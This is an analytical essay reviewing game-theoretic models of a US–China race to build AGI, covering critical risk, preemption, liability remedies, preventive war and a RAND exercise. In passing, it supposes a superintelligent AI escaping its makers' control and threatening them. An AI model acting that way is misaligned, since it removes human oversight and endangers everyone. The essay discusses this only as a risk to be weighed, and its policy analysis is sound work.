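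Abraham and colleagues include the fixed chance in a list of eleven assumptions that later models could change. Others are that the two countries have the same payoffs, know the same things and move at the same time, and that no company or third country takes part. The model also leaves out any move against the rival's programme, such as the sabotage in Root's games. A country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader's mistakes, in which case *g* would be negative and neither would accelerate.

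The model also assumes that one country's acceleration is enough to cause the full cost *c*, even if the cautious country wins. If a race between two accelerating countries cost 35 instead of 25, the critical risk would rise from 0.36 to 0.60, because joining the race would now make things worse. The results also change if only the winner's programme matters, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With *c* at 25, the critical risk then falls from 0.36 to 0.15, since a lone accelerator sometimes loses and does no harm. With *c* at 50, it rises from 0.68 to 0.95, because a cautious country might win and prevent the catastrophe. If *c* is above about 53, a country should stay cautious even if its rival is certain to accelerate.

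### The same assumptions that justify a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a coordination game they call a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of racing usually assume, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

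A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI would have to improve very quickly to give one state such a military advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of the AI would hold the same advantage over their own country, which might end democracy there.

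In the RAND model's terms, whatever makes *A* large also makes *c* large. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, so this link adds to their model. The point about democracy is the least certain to restrain anyone, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to end up with the power themselves.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each state if both cooperate by holding back and 1 if both defect by racing. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) These numbers give a critical risk of 0.89, so a state would hold back unless it put the chance that its rival was racing above 89%.

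Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two disasters equally bad, so it builds. The critical risk in that example is only 0.10, because it equals the chance that building ends in disaster. Katzke and Futerman would want to add the risks of war and tyranny to that 10 percent.

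The argument that verification can be far from perfect rests on mutual restraint being much better than a mutual race. But the critical risk also depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race. If the payoff for holding back alone is −50 instead of 0, the critical risk drops from 0.89 to 0.14, even though the payoffs for mutual restraint and a mutual race are unchanged. A decisive military advantage for the rival could easily be that bad. In that case, the conclusion is safe only if a mutual race would be almost as bad as defeat. With −48 for a mutual race and −50 for holding back alone, for example, the critical risk is 0.80.

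They are also optimistic about detecting violations. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, so inspectors could check for one without learning many military secrets. They concede this would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

### When one country is behind

The race has a leader and a laggard, although it is convenient to assume two equal countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and colleagues, models a race in which one country has a lead and each chooses between racing and pausing. The pause is temporary, so somebody still wins eventually, but safely. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a country's chances of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

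The formulas show how bad losing control has to be before each country prefers to pause. The thresholds below are multiples of the value of a safe win, and apply when the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides the winner.

| Lead | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
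| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the countries are level and losing control is 3 times as bad as a safe win is good, they are in a coordination game with a critical risk of about 0.52. The critical risk is 0.21 when losing control is 2 times as bad, and 0.80 when it is 5 times as bad. Both countries race if the ratio is below 1.6, and both pause without reassurance if it is above 8.9.

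A lead gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it is still likely to win. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The laggard knows that the leader will pause and takes advantage of it, so the problem is not a lack of trust. Both countries would pause only if the laggard believed that losing control was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

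Two changes make a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold for countries that are level in the race falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the outcome lowers it about as much, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite several opinion polls, a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a pause, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. This is better evidence about researchers and voters than about the leaders who would have to order a pause. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the same model, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

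*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks more closely at when a laggard becomes dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, they can deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which represents the enmity between the states and is always less than 1.

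In a simplified version, the laggard expects the leader to win unless the laggard acts now. If the laggard deploys its best technology, it has a 14 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 75 percent chance of losing to the leader anyway. With enmity at 0.6, the expected loss is 0.56 from deploying and 0.60 from waiting, so the laggard deploys. With enmity at 0.3, the expected loss is about 0.34 from deploying and 0.30 from waiting, so it waits.

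A laggard with almost no chance of success also waits, however hostile it is. A laggard is dangerous when it is both hostile and close enough to have a chance. If it catches up, it can often get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better, so the risk falls. When enmity is milder, catching up raises the risk. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard then uses a risky technology only once it has caught up.

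Safety research can increase the total risk in this model. In one example with low enmity, the most powerful version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. When that chance is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker and safer version. Below 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that lowers the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

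A single critical risk cannot summarize this model, because a country's decision depends on what it may learn by waiting as well as on what its rival will do now. But the model shows a limit of the RAND calculation, in which a cautious country gains nothing from the extra time.

### The case that racing wins anyway

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He expects any arms control agreement to be very unstable, because a country that broke out of it could gain that advantage within months.

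*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash's argument that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash argues that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

The essay argues that this figure is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, a country that trusts its rival should hold back once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. How much a country fears losing doesn't affect this threshold.

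Fear of losing does affect the critical risk. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom costs 9, and the chance of doom is 20 percent. In the essay's model, the critical risk is 0.56 if losing costs 1, but only 0.29 if losing costs 5. The countries are still in a coordination game, but each needs to be much surer that the other will hold back. A commenter on the essay suggested that leaders might value winning very highly because a superintelligence could let them live far longer. That would move the point at which the game stops being a coordination game.

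The most complete version of the racing argument is probably *why i think pause is impossible 1*, a LessWrong essay whose author takes the risk of extinction very seriously. It argues that agreements between rivals normally survive because each side expects to be punished later for cheating. Superintelligence could end the rivalry for good, leaving no later chance to punish a cheater. A country could also build it in secret, since the research might look like ordinary AI development or even safety work until the last moment. Limits on data centres might not help, because an unexpected discovery could reduce the computing power required. The most reckless countries would be the most willing to cheat, so countries that paused would leave the development of superintelligence to them.

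If all this is true, the grim trigger is useless, and the countries again face a one-time choice. Caution can still be the better choice, depending on what a country expects its rival to do. With *c* at 25, a country prefers to hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will cheat below 0.36. Secrecy removes the means of lowering that estimate, so the countries are left with whatever suspicions they started with.

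The essay addresses this with minimax regret, a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. The player compares each possible result with the best it could have achieved, and picks the action whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the RAND model with *c* at 25, the worst shortfall is 16 for staying at baseline and 9 for accelerating, so the player accelerates. With *c* at 50, the shortfalls are 16 and 34, so the player stays at baseline. In general, the player accelerates whenever the critical risk is below 0.5 and stays at baseline whenever it is above. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on its assumption that the prize is enormous compared with what a country could lose by pursuing it. A commenter objected that a country that cheats early may be the first to lose control, and that waiting makes losing control less likely as understanding improves. The author doubted that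 anyone could measure such progress well enough to agree on it.

Suspicions can also be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the case for racing assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China's *B* is closer to its *A*, and China is less likely to accelerate than many Americans think.

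The LessWrong essay tentatively suggests that the United States and China develop AI together, so that neither reaches superintelligence alone. In the RAND model, full sharing would make *A* equal to *B* and reduce *g* to zero. The critical risk would then be 1, and neither country would gain by accelerating, even if it were certain that the other was about to.

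## Deploying first when a failure would harm everyone

In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries can hold back, and a large enough shared harm gives them a reason to. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a race in which holding back means letting the rival deploy AGI first, and finds that making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. Tan, a finance researcher, revised the paper in May 2026 and renamed it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

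In investment theory, a firm that can invest now or later usually does better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain, because waiting helps it avoid a costly mistake. Even firms racing for a patent may all hold off. Tan notes that AGI is a very uncertain investment, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan argues that this is because waiting can't protect a country from a catastrophe that its rival causes.

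### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other player is the follower. AGI that works as intended is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't, each player loses *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*. The average payoffs are:

leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

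Suppose the follower gets no share, *V* is 40, *π* is 0.5, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. The leader can expect 20 from working AGI, minus 50 for the possible catastrophe and 10 for deployment, for a total of −40. The follower gets −50, so leading is better by 10, though both results are bad.

If *D* is 1,000, the leader gets −490 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 10. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles.

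### The region between the thresholds

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value of AGI above which a player would rather lead than follow:

preemption threshold = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the value above which deployment is worth its risks:

survival threshold = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]

With the numbers above, the thresholds are 20 and 120. If *D* is 1,000 instead, they are 20 and 1,020. Tan calls the values between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a player expects to lose by deploying AGI but deploys it anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan places the current race between the United States and China in this region but does not estimate *V* or *D* for either country.

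In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's algebra needs two corrections, though neither removes the region. Comparing the two thresholds shows that the region exists when:

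(1 − *π*)*D* > *IS* / (1 − 2*S*)

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of catastrophe is enough. The paper instead gives the condition *D* > [*πV*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*]/(1 − *π*), which depends on the current value of AGI. With *V* at 200, this requires *D* to be above 180. But when *D* is 100, the region still runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 120, which excludes a *V* of 200.

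The other correction concerns a claim added in the revision, that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold grows with *D*. That difference is negative and becomes more negative as *D* grows. The survival threshold minus the preemption threshold grows, from 100 to 1,000 in the example. Deployment would therefore be a mistake over a wider range of values, but no one deploys sooner, because the preemption threshold stays at 20.

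The preemption threshold depends on the probability of safety, *π*, but not on the size of the catastrophe, *D*. Tan assumes that *π* rises with time spent on safety research. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with *D* at 100, the preemption threshold falls from 20 to 12.5 and the break-even value falls from 120 to 37.5. Players then deploy less valuable systems, but the range of values in which they deploy at an expected loss shrinks from 100 to 25.

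### Trusting oneself more than the rival

The cancellation depends on both players' AGI being equally safe, but many developers think theirs would be safer. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of people who justify racing partly by their rivals' shortcomings. The table shows the preemption threshold for a player that estimates a 0.5 probability that its own AGI would be safe, when the follower gets no share.

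| Rival's probability of safety | Threshold, *D* = 100 | Threshold, *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.49 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −180 |

At a threshold of zero, a player would deploy AGI that had no value to it, only to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous version. With *D* at 1,000, a player reaches that threshold if it thinks it is just one percentage point safer than its rival. A worse catastrophe therefore makes a player more eager to deploy if it thinks it is safer than its rival, and more reluctant if it thinks its rival is safer. If both players think they are safer, both become more eager.

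### Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff

Tan argues that nuclear deterrence worked because a state that waited would survive. In the nuclear version of the model, *π* is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and *D* is the cost of retaliation. A state that waits gets 0. It should therefore attack only when the value of a successful strike is above:

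nuclear threshold = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

This threshold rises with *D*, so harsher retaliation makes an attack less attractive. Tan contrasts it with the AGI preemption threshold, which doesn't change with *D*. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he concludes that mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent".

But the nuclear threshold is the same as the survival threshold for AGI when the follower gets no share. Both are 120 in the example. The contrast comes from what Tan assumes the waiting player receives. In the nuclear case, its rival waits too, and there is peace. In the AGI case, its rival deploys. Either assumption is possible in either case:

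| What the rival does if a player waits | Nuclear threshold | AGI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The rival also waits | 120 | 120 |
| The rival goes first | 20 | 20 |

The nuclear figure of 20 is based on the assumption that a state struck first has the same expected loss from a failed strike as its attacker, and loses nothing if the strike succeeds. It would in fact lose a great deal from a successful strike, so its threshold would be lower still. Tan's version of the nuclear standoff leaves out this loss, and with it Schelling's fear of being "a poor second".

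Like the losing team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can't retaliate. But an unsafe AGI would harm the player that deployed it, much as retaliation harms an attacker. That harm should deter a player from deploying if it expects its rival to wait.

### Letting both players wait

Tan's payoffs don't include an outcome in which nobody deploys. The calculation below adds that outcome to Tan's model and gives it a value of 0 for each player.

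With *V* at 40 and *D* at 100, a player gets 0 if both wait, −40 if it deploys first and −50 if its rival does. Ellsberg's formula gives a critical risk of 40/50, or 0.80. With *D* at 1,000, it is 490/500, or 0.98. So a worse catastrophe now favours restraint. When the follower gets no share, the general formula is:

critical risk = 1 − (*πV* − *I*) / [(1 − *π*)*D*]

This has the same form as the result for the RAND model, which is one minus the ratio of the private gain from going first to the shared cost. *D* still cancels when a player compares leading with following, but not when the player compares leading with a world in which nobody has deployed.

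The formula assumes that a player who decides to deploy always deploys first. If the player had only an even chance of deploying before a rival who was also about to deploy, the critical risks would rise to 0.89 and 0.99.

With waiting included, the value of AGI determines which game the players are in. These are the ranges when *D* is 100:

| Value of AGI | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Neither wants to go first, even if the other is about to |
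| 20 to 120 | A coordination game |
| 120 to 220 | A prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 220 | Deployment benefits the two players taken together |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the players face a coordination game, so reassurance can work where Tan expects a race. If *D* rises to 1,000, the players face a coordination game at AGI values up to 1,020. Two players who valued AGI at 150 would then be in a coordination game with a critical risk of 0.87, instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

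Other assumptions also affect the critical risk. Each row below changes one thing from the starting point.

| Situation | Critical risk, *D* = 100 | Critical risk, *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*V* = 40) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AGI is worth 100 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| The rival's probability of safety is 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The follower loses 100 if the leader's AGI works | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Waiting together is worth 10 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

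The fourth row matters most for Tan's argument. Tan describes defeat in the race as the loss of a country's sovereignty, but in the formula a follower that gets no share receives 0 if the leader's AGI works, the same as if nobody had deployed. Counting defeat as a loss of 100 halves the critical risk when *D* is 100, but raising *D* still makes restraint easier.

### Whether the rival is going to wait

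Tan replies that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. On this view, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival will deploy anyway. The critical risk then hardly matters, since the probability that the rival goes first is already close to 1.

Even a probability close to 1 does not always justify deploying first. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will deploy first at 95 percent. With *D* at 100, it does better to deploy. With *D* at 1,000, it loses 475 on average by waiting and 490 by deploying, so it should wait.

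Tan's evidence of a race also consists largely of investment, such as giant data centres and competition for chips. This shows that both countries want to be able to build AGI, but it is weaker evidence of whether either would deploy a system that it thought had an even chance of ruining the world.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that can both stop.

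Each firm in their model keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier brings some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While this risk is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, they never go past a definite limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival, left alone at the frontier, will also prefer to stop. Higher risk brings this limit closer. In one of their examples, doubling the initial risk halves how far the firms can go.

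Fudenberg and Koh's results are closer to Tan's when firms learn of each other's decisions slowly. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Better monitoring helps in the end, but it can make things worse at first. A firm that expects to learn its rival's decision quickly may wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped, when it would otherwise have stopped first.

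In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again as often as they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Their two main equilibria are racing and keeping pace with safety research. In one example, only the racing equilibrium exists when the rate of disaster is below 0.5, and both exist between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

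Tan's model has no range like that last one, even with the option of waiting added. However large *D* is, a player that is *certain* its rival will deploy still prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 20. The models differ in what one player's caution can achieve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer for as long as it stays ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a cautious country might still win and prevent the catastrophe. In Tan's model, one player's caution doesn't prevent the catastrophe, because the rival causes it instead.

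The option of waiting also matters for Tan's claim about "warning shots", or serious but limited accidents. Many people expect such an accident to make governments cooperate. Tan doubts this because a higher estimate of *D* leaves the preemption threshold unchanged and encourages players who think they are safer than their rivals. But if players can wait and *V* is 40, raising both players' estimates of *D* from 100 to 1,000 would raise the critical risk from 0.80 to 0.98.

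People would probably also learn from an accident how *likely* a catastrophe is, which matters even in Tan's original model. If the accident lowered both players' estimates of *π* from 0.5 to 0.2, the preemption threshold would rise from 20 to 50, and players who valued AGI at 40 would no longer want to go first.

### Liability and a shared prize

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One is to make the leader alone pay a penalty, *P*, if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. The preemption threshold becomes:

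[*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*] / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

The 2025 version sets the penalty *P* high enough to raise this to the original survival threshold, but its formula for *P* is wrong. When the follower gets no share, the formula gives zero, although the suicide region then runs from 20 to 120. The correct penalty is 100, the same as *D*.

The revision uses 2*D* instead, because a planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice. With *D* at 100, such a planner would deploy AGI only if it were worth more than 220, and a penalty of 200 raises the preemption threshold to 220. A penalty of 2*D* still accounts for only two victims. If ten countries would each lose 100 in a failure, the planner's threshold would be 1,020 and the penalty would have to be 1,000.

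Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. He therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. But in the formula, the leader pays the penalty only if its AGI fails, whereas a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A deposit of 100 would therefore deter it as much as an even chance of paying a penalty of 200.

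A much smaller deposit can be enough at a particular moment. With *V* at 40, going first is better than going second by only 10, so a deposit of 10 removes the advantage. When the follower gets no share, the required deposit is *πV* − *I*. It doesn't depend on *D*, because the catastrophe cancels here too, but it rises with the value of AGI. It reaches 90 when *V* is 200, so a regulator would have to keep increasing it.

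The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan mentions a windfall clause, under which the winner would commit in advance to distributing part of its gains. The table uses a *D* of 100.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 45% | 200 | 218 |

The thresholds meet at 220, when the follower gets about 45.5 percent. If *D* is 1,000, they meet only when the follower gets about 49.5 percent, almost an equal split. But a smaller share can be enough here too. With *V* at 40, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the critical risk to 1, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000.

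Both remedies depend on someone who can enforce them. A government could demand deposits from companies, but Tan's players are countries, and no authority could easily demand deposits from the United States and China. Sharing the prize creates a commitment problem, because if AGI gives the winner the complete dominance that Tan assumes, the loser will have no way to make the winner keep its promise.

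## Attacking before a rival's AI shifts the balance of power

A country that expects to lose the race, and to have no way of enforcing the winner's promises afterwards, may prefer to fight while it still can. This can happen even if its rival is not planning an attack, because the country fears what the rival could demand once the rival is stronger.

Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of growing Athenian power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think superintelligence could very quickly give one state a decisive advantage if AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement.

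### Why the two sides can't settle

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would go should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, one has a 60 percent chance of winning it by force, and a war would do each side damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker one, so both do better than war under any division that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70.

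In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this worse. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, tests of its abilities are imprecise, and a secret cyberattack might have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

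Another of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if the two governments agree about everything. A side that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell, who also wrote the models of stable crises, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when a large shift in power happens quickly, because the rising side can't concede enough today to make up for what it will take tomorrow.

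Inspections help less with this problem than with a coordination game, because they can show what a rival is building but not how the rival will behave once it has finished.

### A war in two periods

A two-period model shows when the problem leads to war. A declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with a lower probability, *p'*. War reduces its payoff by *c*, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state gives the later period a weight of *δ* relative to the present one.

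- War now is worth *p*(1 + *δ*) − *c* to the declining state.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + *δ*(*p'* − *c*). The rising state can hand over the whole prize today, but later it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting.
- The declining state therefore attacks now when *δ*(*p* − *p'*) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the bargaining power it will lose, weighted by how much it cares about the future. On the right, 1 − *p* is the part of today's prize that it risks by fighting, and *c*(1 − *δ*) is the small extra burden of fighting now instead of later.

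Suppose *p* is 0.6, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.41, so it attacks. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.3, the left side is 0.27, so it waits. With these values, the state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.14.

In the first case, war is worth 1.04 to the declining state and waiting is worth 1.00. A binding promise of a tenth of the later prize would raise the value of waiting to 1.09 and prevent the war. The rising state would prefer this deal to war. If it would also lose 0.1 by fighting, it can expect 0.66 from war, but 0.81 from giving up the whole prize now and keeping nine tenths of the later one. The war happens because nothing would force the rising state to keep its promise.

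The inequality has no term for the chance that the rising state is about to attack. The declining state attacks even if it is certain its rival is peaceful, so its choice does not depend on how strongly it suspects an attack, and there is no critical risk to calculate. The closest equivalent is the 0.14, which measures how far a state can expect to decline before it would rather fight.

The next table changes one number at a time in the example where *p'* is 0.1.

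| Situation | War now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.04 | 1.00 | Attack |
| The later chance of winning is 0.3 | 1.04 | 1.18 | Wait |
| The chance of winning now is 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Wait |
| War costs 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | Wait |
| The later period counts twice as much as the present | 1.70 | 1.00 | Attack |

The inequality is wrong for the fourth row. It predicts an attack because 0.45 is more than 0.42, but this assumes that the declining state would fight later even at a loss. A state with a 0.1 chance of winning a war that costs 0.2 would give in instead. When *p'* is below *c*, the state should attack only if *p*(1 + *δ*) − *c* is more than 1, so the cost of war counts in full. This is the relevant case for nuclear powers, since a nuclear war could cost far more than any prize.

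The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the rising state will hand over the whole of today's prize if it has to. In the second row, the declining state waits only if it receives at least 86 percent. A government that thought its rival was bluffing would probably offer much less, which could start a war that the inequality doesn't predict.

### Who is most likely to attack

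Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. Based on this analysis, they think states are more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

The two-period model suggests a reason for that order. Suppose a laggard has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and expects this to fall to 0.1 once its rival has AGI. A leader that already has AGI has a 0.9 chance and expects this to fall to 0.5 once its rival catches up. Both expect their chances to fall by 0.4. But with *δ* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1, war is worth 0.85 to the laggard, so 85 percent of today's prize would be enough to keep it at peace. War is worth 1.61 to the leader, while waiting is worth at most 1.36, so no concession would satisfy it. The leader risks little by fighting because it will probably win.

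Heavy enough losses from war would restrain the leader too. If its losses were 0.8 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.91 to the leader, and it would do better to wait. A leader would therefore attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it believed its AI could prevent most of the retaliation, and it is far from certain that the AI could.

The potential attacker's beliefs matter just as much. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, sums up Burdette and Demelash's research by saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe AI will be powerful. A leader who sees AI as an ordinary technology might wait, expecting a rival's data centres to change the balance of power only slightly, but one who expects them to give the rival a decisive advantage could attack. Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for AI experts, because explaining to governments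 how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

Some politicians are already encouraging the more dangerous belief. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives a rival government reason to expect a very low *p'*. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues more cautiously that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. On this view, a state that came second would have more time and bargaining power than the slogan implies.

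### Sudden and uncertain shifts

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the model, the declining state's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.1 in the last, and war at the start is worth 1.53. If the chance falls to 0.1 immediately after the first period, waiting is worth at most 1.08, so the declining state attacks. If it falls to 0.4 in the second period and 0.1 in the third, waiting can be worth 1.59, because the rising state can make a second large concession in the middle period, while the declining state is still strong enough to demand one.

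Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that faster development could improve stability. She sees the main danger in the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. A shorter race leaves less time for misjudging a rival's progress, but a sudden shift in power can start a war even when nobody has misjudged anything. Faster development is therefore safer only if it shortens the period of ambiguity without making the shift more abrupt.

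*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language posting of a RAND abstract, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

The model can produce both effects. Suppose the declining state isn't sure that its rival will pull ahead, and that its chance of winning stays at 0.6 if the rival doesn't. With the original numbers, the state attacks only if it thinks the shift is at least 91 percent likely. Now suppose that a rival with AGI could also end the state's independence, an outcome the state values at −1, while if it lost a war today it would lose only the prize. The state then attacks once it thinks this outcome is more than 30 percent likely.

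These percentages resemble a critical risk, but they refer to the chance that the rival will *become* dangerous. A government can't lower them by showing that its forces are off alert.

A preventive motive on one side can still create a preemptive motive on the other. If the United States believed that China was considering an attack on its data centres, it might want to strike first, and it would then have a critical risk in the ordinary sense. It would fear an attack within the next week, even though China's own fear was about the next decade. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries that AI has made a nuclear first strike possible could leave states quick to launch in a crisis.

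Root examined how such pressures combine in his game models of the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries choose sabotage. He then added, in turn, "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition made the competition more intense and less stable. Repeated play works differently in Abraham and colleagues' model, where the prospect of future rounds helps two countries stay cautious under a grim trigger.

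### How American advisers reacted in an exercise

Models assume that governments can estimate these quantities. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots in which people tried to do so. The researchers ran it six times. Participants joined a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor, considered courses of action that their staffs presented, and recommended to the President how to respond.

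The exercise had two turns. In the first, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement, which both rested on technical claims that they couldn't easily check. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a *durable* first-mover advantage. In the model's terms, they were trying to estimate *p'* and how long it would stay low.

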